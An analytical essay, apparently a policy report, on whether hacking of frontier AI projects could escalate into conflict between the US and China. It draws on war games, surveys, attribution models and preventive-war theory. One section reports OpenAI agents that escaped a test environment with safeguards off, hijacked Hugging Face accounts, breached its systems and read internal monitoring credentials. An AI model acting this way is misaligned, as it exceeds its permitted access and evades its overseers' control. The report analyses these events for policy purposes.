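Iran and North Korea, the targets of past sabotage, were also far weaker than the United States and poorly placed to retaliate. Besides Stuxnet, which targeted Iran's nuclear programme, the clearest attempt to hold back a strategic programme by hacking is the American effort to disrupt North Korean missile tests. Valeriano and Jensen say this effort avoided escalation but failed to stop the programme. China could retaliate in many more ways, and it might see a frontier model as worth a larger risk.

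Healey and Snyder's distinction between balanced competition and competition for dominance helps explain those higher stakes. In balanced competition, each side seeks what gains it can without expecting to dominate, and holds back because it would lose more than it gained by escalating. In a competition for dominance, the loser must live under the winner's rules, and both sides will take larger risks to avoid that. Most spying and theft in the datasets resembles balanced competition, but a contest over AI would be closer to a competition for dominance if both governments expected it to produce a lasting winner.

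Healey and Snyder also suspect that states have shown restraint in cyberspace because of the wider peace among the great powers. These powers have not fought each other directly since 1945, and they have avoided open armed attacks on one another of any kind, including by hacking. If so, the restraint in the data may end when that peace does. Healey and Snyder point out that colonial rivalry also seemed to let the great powers release tension safely in the years before the First World War.

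Michael Fischerkeller, who helped develop the theory behind persistent engagement, has similar doubts despite being on the other side of the debate. Two states may be rivals for decades but in a military crisis for only a few weeks, and studies of rivalry were not designed to isolate those weeks. In the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises* (2022), he argues that research therefore gives no basis for confidence about how cyber operations would affect such a crisis, including whether they would calm it. Almost all the evidence comes from periods without a crisis, and an American operation against a Chinese data centre in such a period is very different from the same operation during a blockade of Taiwan.

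## What do war games and surveys show?

Governments have seldom had to decide how to respond to a serious cyberattack during a crisis, so researchers study invented crises instead. Some survey large numbers of people about how their country should respond to an imaginary attack. Others run war games in which small teams play a cabinet. Researchers can change one detail of the story between groups, such as whether the attackers used malware or explosives, and measure how much it matters.

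People in these studies mostly held back after cyberattacks, as states have in practice. Participants were less restrained when an attack killed someone. In the largest crisis game, teams that held a cyber weapon acted more boldly than teams that feared one.

### Does hacking provoke people less than bombing?

In 2019 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider published a survey experiment on how Americans would want to respond to an attack. Slides by Schneider, released by NSI (2018), describe nine versions of an attack on a US power plant. The attackers used hacking, conventional weapons or a nuclear weapon, and they caused economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout. Kreps and Schneider found respondents less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects, so support for air strikes in return depended on more than the damage. They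 explained that people want revenge, but the virtual nature of hacking makes the threat feel smaller.

Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, examined when this difference disappears. They showed 1,848 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel professionally made television news reports of terrorist attacks on railways. The reports varied in whether the terrorists used hacking or conventional means and whether anyone died. When nobody died, viewers were much less likely to support military strikes after a cyberattack than after a conventional one. When people died, support was equally high for both. Anger explained the wish to retaliate better than anxiety or a sense of threat did.

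By this measure, the public would be unlikely to demand air strikes over a sabotaged training run, which wastes time and money but kills nobody. Tampering with a data centre's power or cooling is riskier, because it could start a fire that kills technicians. The attackers in the news reports were terrorists, though, and people may judge a rival government differently.

### Secrecy and doubt

People may show more restraint after hacking than after bombing partly because hackers are usually harder to identify. In *Responding to uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) varied the method of an attack, the damage it did, how long the government took to identify the culprit and how sure it was. Support for retaliation was high whatever the scale of the damage, which suggests that deaths are not the only thing that makes people want to hit back. Covertness mattered most, as fewer people wanted to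 retaliate when the government took a long time to name the attacker or was unsure. The effect was the same after physical attacks that were similarly covert.

If so, better monitoring at AI developers may also put more pressure on their governments to retaliate, because the companies could prove sooner who stole from them.

In *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, Jardine, Porter and Shandler showed 2,025 Americans pairs of cyberattacks and asked whether to retaliate, and against whom. In an example from Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), intelligence agencies are 70% certain that China carried out one attack and 40% certain that the United Kingdom carried out the other. Respondents were less willing to retaliate when the government was less certain, but the size of this effect depended on the suspect. Results averaged over many suspected countries are therefore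 a poor guide to how Americans would react if the suspect were China.

Most of these scenarios involve damage, but AI developers' most common loss so far has been through copying. The nearest survey evidence concerns the SolarWinds hack, which came to light in 2020. Hackers had used a software update to spy on American government agencies and companies, and the United States later identified them as Russian intelligence officers. Politicians of both parties called for retaliation, but a survey found the public highly sceptical, according to The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*. The case suggests that theft alone would not create much public pressure for force, though stolen weights might provoke a stronger reaction if people believed the thief could use them as a weapon.

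### Cadets who would use force

The strongest evidence that cyberattacks can create a demand for force comes from *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026), which surveyed 735 future army officers at West Point, the US Military Academy. Each cadet read about an attack on American forces in Somalia that killed or injured four soldiers and eight civilians. The attack was either armed or cyber, and came from the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor. The cadets then chose a response from a list that ranged from doing nothing to a physical attack on a state.

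After a cyberattack, 40.7% of participants chose a reply that Sukin and Hedgecock counted as escalation, compared with 5.0% after an armed attack. About a third answered a cyberattack with physical force. Only 12% answered an armed attack with a cyber operation, so few participants saw hacking as a way to calm a conflict that had already turned physical.

The gap between 40.7% and 5.0% is partly a product of how the two scholars defined escalation. Bombing in reply to hacking counted, but bombing in reply to bombing did not. When the Iranian army itself had used armed force, no reply on the list could count as escalation at all. Sukin and Hedgecock acknowledge this problem, and compare the cadets' answers with what they would expect from people choosing at random:

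| Attack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents | Escalation if cadets chose at random | Escalation the cadets chose |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 43% | 54% |
| Armed | 29% | 9% |

Cadets escalated more than chance would predict after a cyberattack, but their restraint after an armed attack was a bigger departure from chance. They were also about eight percentage points less likely to choose a physical attack on a state, the gravest reply available, after a cyberattack than after an armed one. The experiment therefore shows that many cadets would answer a harmful hack with physical force, usually against the insurgents and not against Iran, but not that hacking makes them want more violence than bombing does.

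The same pair earlier found that covertness reduces support for retaliation, but that experiment measured something different. It varied how certain the government was about the attacker, while the cadets mostly knew who had attacked them, even if Iran could deny it. Denying an attack may give little protection if nobody believes the denial.

### Players who hold a cyber weapon

These experiments ask how people react to a cyberattack. Others ask what people do in a crisis when they can launch one themselves.

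*What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation* (Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano, Atlantic Council, 2019) describes a crisis simulation that the polling firm YouGov ran as a survey of about 1,000 adults each in the United States, Russia and Israel. Two invented nuclear powers, Green and Purple, were rivals in a territorial dispute. The researchers varied whether a cyber incident set off the crisis and whether Green could use cyber operations in reply. Few of the 2,993 people who gave usable answers wanted Green to escalate: 15.8% of Russians, 9.9% of Americans and 5.5% of Israelis. These shares barely changed from one version of the crisis to another.

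Jensen and Valeriano conclude that cyber operations are an "offramp", a way for a state to respond without using force. The best support for this comes from the Americans who chose a proportionate reply. Without cyber options, 110 of them chose a show of military force, compared with 66 with cyber options. Part of the drop is probably because people with more choices tend to pick each one less often. Private diplomatic warnings also fell, from 179 to 144, and sanctions fell from 125 to 88. But shows of force fell most, so the cyber options probably replaced some of them. The evidence from Russian respondents is weaker. They chose to de-escalate about five percentage points more often when they had cyber options, a difference small enough to be chance.

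Players in earlier war games were also cautious. Schneider reviewed games that American officials played between 2011 and 2016 and found that the officials used offensive cyber weapons only after conventional strikes had begun, partly because they feared nuclear escalation.

Players in a later, larger game were much less cautious. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a game with 580 players in 115 teams, run at places including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway and Argentina. Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose equally strong neighbour had seized a disputed region. In a second, more serious scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

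The researchers varied whether teams learned that they had secret access to the neighbour's nuclear command system, which would probably let them cut off its ability to launch. They also varied whether teams learned that the neighbour had the same access to theirs.

| What the team had | Nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Cyberattack on nuclear command, second scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
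|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Weapon and weakness | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | Just over 30%* | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Just over 30%* | 0% |

*Combined figure for the teams that had no weapon. These teams wrote one into their plans anyway.

Teams with only the weakness were the least likely to go on alert in the second scenario, and many of their players said it had made them more careful about nuclear weapons. Many scholars had expected the weakness to be the danger, because a state that fears losing control of its nuclear weapons might use them early. Teams with the weapon were bolder, which Schneider and colleagues attribute to overconfidence. They had described the weapon and the weakness in nearly identical, hedged language, but players tended to trust the description of the weapon and play down the weakness. Many players also thought a covert cyberattack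 was less escalatory than other options, even when it targeted a rival's nuclear command.

The weapon also encouraged other kinds of attack. Of the 43 teams that planned to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces in the second scenario, 39 relied on the cyberattack, 19 of them alongside other military action. The other four planned a physical campaign without it.

Some war-game teams passed authority to launch nuclear weapons down to lower-ranking commanders, or automated the decision, so that a cyberattack could not stop them from retaliating. One team told its commanders to answer a successful attack on the command system with a nuclear strike. These plans might deter an attack, but they would make an accident more likely.

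The researchers deliberately made the weapon more effective than a real one is likely to be, to see whether even a very strong one would matter. Real access might not work, and *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that a network's structure determines how feasible and effective an attack on it would be. There were also few teams. If the four groups were about equal in size, roughly six teams with the weapon alone and about three with both used nuclear weapons.

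The parallel with AI is loose, because ruining a training run would not disarm anyone. But the same overconfidence could affect a government with secret access to a rival's data centre. Its officials might assume that an attack would work, that nobody would trace it and that the victim would regard it as minor. The game gives some reason to think that intelligent, experienced people would make all three assumptions.

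### Games about AI

On 21 July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran *Red Kraken*, an exercise simulating a crisis over Taiwan in summer 2027. In the scenario, China wanted to delay American forces on their way to the region. Republican and Democratic members of two US House committees played the US government. An AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government.

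Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and railways, and five involved AI, such as software that plans shipments. A side won a target by placing at least three more tokens there than its opponent. In the first of three moves, the agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days. In the second, it attacked ports again, along with the logistics software and IT companies that serve the military's contractors. In the third, it attacked AI logistics software that the Americans had left undefended, including its training data and model inputs.

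That last move was the closest any team in these games came to sabotaging AI. But it targeted cargo-scheduling software, and the aim was to slow the US military, not AI research. The exercise also provides little evidence about escalation, since the American team spent its tokens on defence. CSIS recommends that future games vary the risk of escalation.

CSIS overstates the result when it says the exercise showed how well a trained agent can imitate Beijing. The agent learned from past Chinese operations and then acted in ways that resembled them, which does not show that China's leaders would make the same choices in a crisis unlike any they have faced. The exercise is better evidence of where American defences are weak, because an undefended system is open to any attacker.

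RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises tested how officials respond when they don't know who attacked. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions with 50 participants in total, beginning in spring 2025. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and the rest were analysts. They played the heads of departments who advise the US president on national security. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack had hit vehicles, robots, drones and infrastructure across the country, and 26 people had died in Los Angeles. The researchers did not vary the story between groups, so the sessions show how participants reasoned but not what caused their choices.

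In the first half, nobody knew who was responsible, and the advice depended on whom participants suspected:

- If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war. They wanted an assertive response to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China.
- If it was an AI system acting on its own, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks and stop it spreading.

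A government could hardly do the first and the third at once. In the second half, participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. A president who had followed the advice for responding to a Chinese attack would by then have been mobilising against China, the country whose help the United States most needed.

Participants found some measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. But when they could not tell whether more attacks were coming, they leaned towards more aggressive responses. Doubt about who had attacked reduced support for retaliation in the surveys, but fear of further attacks seems to increase it. A government that has just discovered an intruder in its leading AI laboratory is likely to feel both doubt and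 fear.

None of these games or surveys tested a theft of model weights or the sabotage of a training run. In a useful experiment, researchers would tell some teams that a rival had copied their best model, others that the rival had sabotaged the training of their next one, and others that a training run had failed for unknown reasons. The third group matters because a real developer might spend weeks looking for an ordinary bug before anyone suspected sabotage.

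### What players can tell us about leaders

Experiments like these are most useful for comparisons. Schneider randomly chose which teams got the cyber weapon, so the weapon is the most likely reason those teams behaved differently. The percentages themselves are much less informative. Although 9% of teams used nuclear weapons in the graver scenario, a real government wouldn't necessarily do so 9% of the time, because the players faced no risk of dying from their decisions.

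Games can also reveal ideas that a questionnaire would miss. Without prompting, teams that had no cyber weapon came up with the ideas of inventing one and handing launch decisions to a machine. Schneider told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that her games are like a National Security Council sitting around a table. The small groups argue about what to do, as advisers do in a real crisis. Players can become very absorbed, and the American strategist Thomas Schelling recalled participants who treated a game as something that could be real.

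Most players are not leaders, however. In Schneider's game, 56% of players were senior professionals, but only 15% called themselves experts on cyber issues and 16% on nuclear issues. Cadets tend to be more hawkish than civilians and are many years away from advising a president. Surveys of the public measure the pressure a leader might feel, but the leader can resist that pressure or avoid it by keeping the attack secret.

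The format also shows only whether people would take the first step, not whether two sides would keep responding to each other until neither could stop. Schneider's teams faced no opponent who responded to their moves, and the survey respondents chose a single reply. In one of Schneider's teams, a player acting as head of state wanted to use nuclear weapons and reported being "overruled and impeached" by the others, whereas real advisers can argue with a president but can't remove one in the middle of a meeting.

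The largest gap in the evidence concerns China. The survey respondents were American, British, Israeli and Russian, and 71% of the players in Schneider's game were American. Only one game included China, and a machine played that role. Nationality clearly matters, since Russians in Jensen and Valeriano's simulation were almost three times as likely to escalate as Israelis.

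## Can a state tell spying from preparation for sabotage?

A government that finds an intruder in its networks usually cannot tell from the intrusion alone whether the purpose is spying or preparation for sabotage. It has to infer the purpose from indirect evidence, such as which systems the intruder chose. This is harder with an AI laboratory than with most targets, because a spy and a saboteur would want to reach many of the same machines.

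### The cybersecurity dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself frighten another, which responds by arming. In 2017, Ben Buchanan applied this idea to hacking in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*. He argues that a targeted cyberattack requires slow preparation, because hackers have to study the network and adapt their code to it. A government that only wants to be able to retaliate in some future war must therefore break in during peacetime.

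Governments also break into networks to defend their own. In one example that Buchanan takes from the documents Edward Snowden leaked, the NSA was tracking a Chinese hacking group it called BYZANTINE CANDOR and broke into five of the computers the group worked from. It found the source code of the group's new tools and information on its future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials. This helped American defenders prepare, but if the Chinese operators had noticed the intrusion, they would have seen a foreign power that could wipe their machines. According to Buchanan, the attacks that wiped computers at Saudi Aramco, Sony and the Sands casino company needed no more access than a defensive intrusion does.

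Buchanan expects leaders to fall back on how much they trust the intruding state, how important the network is and how threatening they find intrusions in general. A nervous government may decide that an attack is close and try to pre-empt it.

Some scholars are less worried. In a roundtable on Buchanan's book at ISSF, an international security forum, one contributor quotes Jon Lindsay's remark that "awareness of the cybersecurity dilemma may help to disarm it." Governments that spy know that most of the intruders they find are spying too. The many recorded intrusions that drew no reply support this view. Buchanan also accepts that states tolerate spying much more readily than foreign troops, even troops sent only to watch for an attack. He expects that tolerance to fail when spying is especially threatening or could lead directly to an attack, and access to a rival's leading AI project may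 meet both conditions.

### Inside a training cluster

A training cluster is a large group of chips that work together to train one model. While it runs, it regularly saves copies of the weights so that engineers can resume after a failure. Those copies are what a thief wants, and an engineer's account that can read them can often overwrite them too. Most of the other systems around the cluster are similarly useful for both purposes:

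| What the intruder reaches | Use to a spy | Use to a saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| Saved copies of the weights | Gives the spy the model itself | Can be deleted or altered |
| Training software and settings | Reveals the developer's methods | Allows a fault that spoils the run |
| Training logs | Show how close the developer is to a new model | Show when an attack would waste the most work |
| Power and cooling controls | Little, beyond engineering details | Can stop the chips |

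An intrusion into the power and cooling controls suggests sabotage, because they hold few secrets, but an intrusion elsewhere reveals little about its purpose. A large outgoing transfer of data suggests theft, but a state might copy a model first and sabotage its successor later. If the intruder has changed nothing, the developer learns only that the intruder has not done any damage yet.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) reviews 48 propositions about cyber conflict collected by Jason Healey, Robert Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog. One is that attack is a "lesser included case" of espionage, meaning that anyone who can spy on a system already has most of what they need to attack it. The reverse is less reliable, because a saboteur who has reached a data center's cooling pumps may have no way to reach the model weights. An intruder found only in the pumps is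 therefore more alarming than one found only in the training logs, even though the logs are worth more.

### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

American officials have judged an intruder's purpose with some confidence at least twice. Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group whose intrusions became public in 2024, broke into American telephone companies and collected call records and, for a small number of people in politics and government, the contents of some calls and messages. Intelligence services have always wanted this kind of information, and few people doubted that the group was spying.

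Volt Typhoon, another Chinese group, entered the networks of water, energy, transport and communications providers. In February 2024 American agencies reported that it had kept access to some of them for at least five years. They concluded with high confidence that the group was pre-positioning for a crisis or war. Their main reason was that its behaviour did not fit ordinary spying, and neither did its choice of targets such as water utilities, which hold few secrets.

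This reasoning works best when the target is of little interest to spies. It would be much weaker for an AI developer, since almost any intruder would have a good reason to spy there. It has limits even for telephone companies, because a group with deep access to a phone network might also be able to disrupt it.

China has publicly denied responsibility for Volt Typhoon. But the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had spoken indirectly about the intrusions at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024, and that the Americans present took the remarks as an admission and a warning not to support Taiwan. Hidden access can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it, while spying depends on secrecy, so a government that privately hints at its access is probably not just spying. However, a hint also helps the victim find and remove the intruder, which gives a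 state a strong reason to say nothing even if it is preparing for sabotage. Its silence therefore doesn't show which purpose the access serves.

### How likely must sabotage be before a state responds?

A state may reasonably respond to sabotage that it thinks unlikely. The following example uses invented numbers to show why.

State A finds an implant (hidden software that gives an intruder continuing access) in the cluster that trains its best model. A is sure that state B put it there. From past experience, A estimates a 10% chance that B is preparing sabotage and a 90% chance that B is only spying.

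A's engineers then find that the implant can change files as well as read them. They believe that 90% of implants meant for sabotage can do this, and so can 50% of those meant for spying, because spies often use general-purpose tools. Out of 100 discovered implants, 10 would be meant for sabotage, and 9 of those could change files. Of the 90 meant for spying, 45 could. So 9 of the 54 implants that could change files would be meant for sabotage, which raises the chance of sabotage from 10% to about 17%.

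Suppose that undetected sabotage would do A eight times as much harm as responding now, and that a response would prevent it. Waiting then does more expected harm than responding once the chance of sabotage exceeds one in eight, or 12.5%. The engineers' close look raised the chance above that threshold, so A now responds instead of waiting, even though spying is still five times as likely as sabotage.

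Responding is sensible for A on these numbers, because its total loss would be 54 if it responded in all 54 cases and 72 if it waited in all of them. But in 45 of those cases, A would be acting against B when B was only spying, and B would know that.

Small changes to the assumptions reverse the result. If responding were 50% more harmful to A, perhaps because B might hit back, the threshold would rise to almost 19% and A would wait. If A trusted B more and initially put the chance of sabotage at 5%, the same discovery would raise that estimate to only about 9%. If a crisis made A start from 20%, its estimate would exceed the threshold before anyone examined the implant. Trust and the value of the target, which Buchanan expects to sway leaders, therefore affect the decision at least as much as the technical evidence.

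The evidence can also reassure A. If the engineers had found that the implant could only read files, the chance of sabotage would have fallen to about 2%.

How sure A must be that B is preparing sabotage also depends on how A plans to respond. Shutting B out of the network is easy and provokes little reaction, so A should do it however small the chance of sabotage. Attacking B's own cluster is much riskier and needs stronger evidence. The danger of escalation is greatest if A doubts that it has found every implant, because it could then no longer rely on defense alone.

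### When the culprit is uncertain too

In the example, A knew that B was responsible. If A were only 70% sure, the chance that B was preparing sabotage would be 70% of 17%, or just under 12%. That is below the threshold, so A would not act against B. Such doubt can restrain a victim, but it also encourages attackers who expect to escape blame.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) presents a mathematical model in which several potential attackers face one defender, who sees only an unreliable signal of whether an attack has occurred and who carried it out. The defender gains by retaliating against the actual attacker and loses by retaliating against anyone else. Each potential attacker weighs the benefit of attacking against the risk of retaliation.

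A defender can miss an attack, blame the wrong attacker or raise a false alarm, and all three have happened. Iran blamed faulty parts and incompetent engineers while Stuxnet was wrecking its centrifuges. In 1998 the Pentagon suspected Iraq of breaking into its networks and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the intrusions seemed to come from. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee raised an alarm over Russian hackers who turned out to be testers working for the party's Michigan branch.

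The main result is that attackers make one another bolder. If one of them attacks more often, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others can attack at lower risk. A defender that concentrates on its most aggressive rival therefore makes it easier for the others to avoid blame. American authorities say Russia's military intelligence service used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. In the model, the states most worth impersonating are those that attack often and whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. China has a reputation for hacking, and Baliga and colleagues suggest that fear of impostors helps explain why Washington has been slow to retaliate for intrusions that appear to come from there. That reputation would also give an intruder in an American AI laboratory an obvious reason to make the intrusion look Chinese.

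Better attribution usually strengthens deterrence, but not always. In one example, Iran faces attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who is responsible. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks. Israel attacks on four out of five opportunities and Saudi Arabia on half. Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but a third of them look Saudi. It can no longer trust a signal that points to Saudi Arabia, so it stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia then attacks more, which makes signals that point to Israel less reliable too. In the end, Iran never retaliates, and both rivals attack whenever they can.

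Looking for certainty can also backfire. In another example, the United States discovers a snippet of code that only North Korea uses and that appears in a quarter of North Korean attacks. Because an attack without the snippet now looks more like a false alarm, the United States retaliates half as often when the snippet is missing, so the chance that North Korea attacks rises from one in four to one in three.

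AI developers should pair tools for detecting intruders with tools for identifying them, because a government that repeatedly finds anonymous intruders in its laboratories and never responds may not deter anyone.

Baliga and colleagues also find that giving the defender a more destructive way to retaliate always improves deterrence. Adding a milder one can weaken it, because an unsure defender will be tempted to use it when it should use the severe one. This result is a poor argument for threatening air strikes over a hacked data centre, because the model ends when the defender retaliates and the attacker never strikes back. Their advice for a defender that can commit to a policy in advance is more useful here. Such a defender should generally threaten more retaliation than it would choose in the moment, but it may do better to hold back when the evidence about who attacked is especially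 ambiguous.

### How Washington and Beijing read each other

American officials regard Volt Typhoon as preparation for an attack, and China has made a similar charge against the United States. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. The ministry said the Americans had first stolen data from employees' phones, then attacked the centre's network and tried to reach its high-precision timing system so they could disable it later. Telephone networks, banks and power companies depend on accurate time, but the time is not a secret. Chinese officials could therefore conclude, as American officials had about water utilities, that an intruder there wanted more than information.

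Neither Washington nor Beijing accepts the other's interpretation of the intrusions. Each has evidence about the other's intrusions, most of it classified, and knows of defensive or precautionary reasons for its own. The American memorandum of August 2026 counts gathering information for a later attack as surveillance, so Beijing has little reason to assume that an American intruder that has done no damage is harmless.

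Chinese officials now also worry about American AI models themselves. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six major AI risks in the journal of China's internet regulator. He named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). Chen wrote that "some countries and organizations" could now find software flaws rapidly and in large numbers, and that this seriously threatened China's critical infrastructure. He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China or mention China's own hacking operations.

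Chen was describing what the models could do rather than anything that had been done with them, and security dilemmas usually begin with this kind of worry about capabilities. The fear has some basis, given the reports in June that Anthropic was helping the NSA use Mythos for offensive operations. Anthropic probably sees a model that finds software flaws mainly as a way for companies to fix them, but a Chinese official has to plan for the possibility that the NSA will find the flaws first.

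The article also had other purposes. Chen warned first about threats to the Communist Party's political security, and he presented China as an open alternative to an American technological monopoly. The article appeared days after Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group, including two operators it identified as undergraduates in Hunan, had used Claude to look for unknown software flaws. The article is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately expect the United States to do, but good evidence that the ministry responsible for judging foreign intrusions now associates the leading American models with attacks on infrastructure.

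### What AI agents change

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with little or no human direction. States and criminals already use agents for hacking. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a China-linked group had used Claude for a sophisticated spying operation with minimal human input, according to Just Security.

Lee recounts the findings of Dream, an Israeli security firm, on the July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government, which Dream called the first near-autonomous AI attack on a government. Over four days, up to eight agents mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. They then turned to the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. Personnel records are a normal target for spies, but an energy company could interest a spy or a saboteur. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an AI-agent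 intrusion and reported no disruption, so the purpose of that last step is still unclear.

It is also unclear who the attackers were. They are suspected of links to China, but the ministry named no source. The tool combined two open-source agent frameworks, and Dream could not determine which model ran it. Investigators have often recognised hacking groups by their custom-made tools, which is harder when groups use the same ones. Anthropic could see the spying operation that used Claude because the model ran on its servers. The developer of an open-weight model has no such view when hackers run it on their own machines. Shared tools and open-weight models make impersonation easier and leave more victims in the position that Baliga and colleagues warn about, knowing they were attacked but not by whom.

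Agents also make intrusions more frequent. The Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 found that state-affiliated Chinese groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models to scout targets and write malicious software. In the worked example, A would respond wrongly to 45 of every 100 implants it found, so finding twice as many would double its mistakes. But people also get used to frequent intrusions. Taiwan's government networks faced about 2.4 million attempts a day in 2024 and 2.63 million in 2025, and Lee found that officials and business people there mentioned such numbers without much alarm. That may keep tempers down, but it also makes a serious intrusion easier to miss.

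Faster attacks leave a government less time to decide whether it is facing a spy. But the best-documented case of an agent attack suggests that investigators need much longer to find the culprit than to reconstruct what happened. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it had used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It still did not know who was behind the attack or which model they had used, and it reported the matter to law enforcement.

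Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. The company had been testing their hacking abilities with some safeguards switched off, and the models had escaped the test environment and gone looking for the test answers.

Warning signs had appeared earlier. CNA's *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reports that the agents had hijacked user accounts on Hugging Face in May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff misjudged an alert in June.

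| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI's agents hijack Hugging Face user accounts and probe the site for weaknesses |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity, and staff decide that the test can continue |
| 9 to 13 July | The agents carry out the main intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack and cannot say who did it |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its models did it |

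Hugging Face learned who was responsible about ten days after the weekend of the attack, when OpenAI told it that OpenAI's own models were behind the breach. Both companies were American, they were on good terms, and OpenAI had the records. A Chinese company in OpenAI's position might have had to ask its government before admitting anything, and an American victim might not have believed it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent", which few officials would say so quickly about a rival state.

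The security expert Bruce Schneier made the same comparison in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). He asks readers to imagine that a Chinese company's model had done this, and concludes, "This would be an international crisis." That is a plausible guess. The intruders had gained complete control of at least one of Hugging Face's production machines and could probably have done much more damage than they did. Their real aim would have sounded like an unlikely excuse. One clue did suggest that this was not an ordinary attacker. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* reports a remark by Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, that the intruder was browsing cybersecurity datasets instead of anything a human could sell. Yet a foreign intelligence service might also want data on how to train models to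 hack.

An AI developer that finds an intruder in its cluster must now consider whether its own models are responsible. Axios reports that during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the company's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. A security team that found the traces without knowing about the test might well have suspected a foreign state. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

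Experts disagree about how to describe such events. Hannes Cools of the University of Amsterdam told NPR (*OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*) that people chose to switch off the safeguards and that OpenAI was wrong to say the model had gone rogue. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said the agent "did this hack all by itself". They can both be right, since OpenAI was responsible for the test but did not order the attack. That distinction matters greatly to a government deciding whether to retaliate, because responsibility may justify a demand for compensation, but only an order would show hostile intent.

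Governments that use agents for hacking could face the same problem with higher stakes. Just Security warns that agents that slip out of control during a real operation could hit the wrong targets, do more damage than planned or interfere with other American operations. The victim would see a state's tools doing damage the state had not intended. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises, officials wanted to confront China if it had launched the attack and cooperate with it if an AI system had.

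Nina Kollars, another contributor to the ISSF roundtable, pointed out that the security dilemma is a theory about states, in which a government acts with some purpose even if its rival misreads that purpose. After the Hugging Face case, a government caught preparing sabotage could blame an AI test that went wrong, and a government giving that explanation truthfully might be unable to prove it.

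## Does frontier AI give states a reason to strike first?

A government that is rightly sure a rival has no plan to harm it could still sabotage the rival's AI project because it expects the finished model to leave it much weaker for good. Such an attack would be preventive rather than preemptive, and political scientists have long studied this motive in the theory of preventive war.

### Why a rising state can't bind itself

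In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight, given that war destroys things both sides want. They could agree beforehand on something similar to the result they expect from a war and avoid the destruction. One of his answers was that a state may be unable to commit itself to a bargain. A state that is growing stronger can offer generous terms today, but nothing will hold it to them once it can demand better, so its declining rival may prefer to fight while the odds are still good.

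*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a 2006 article by Robert Powell as the standard account of how a shift in power can lead to conflict even between states that know everything about each other.

In an example with invented numbers, states A and B are quarrelling over something worth 10 a year for the next ten years, or 100 in all. If they fight now, A has a 60% chance of winning, the winner takes everything, and each side loses 10 in the fighting. Fighting is therefore worth 50 to A and 30 to B on average. Both would do better with a peaceful division that gave A 55 and B 45.

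Now suppose A's chance of winning will drop to 20% next year. With nine years left and 90 still at stake, war would then be worth only 8 to A, so B could offer A 8 and keep 82. Even if B gave A all 10 at stake this year, A would end up with only 18. A does better by fighting now for 50. Both states would still prefer the 55–45 split to war, but A knows that B would break the agreement once A is weaker.

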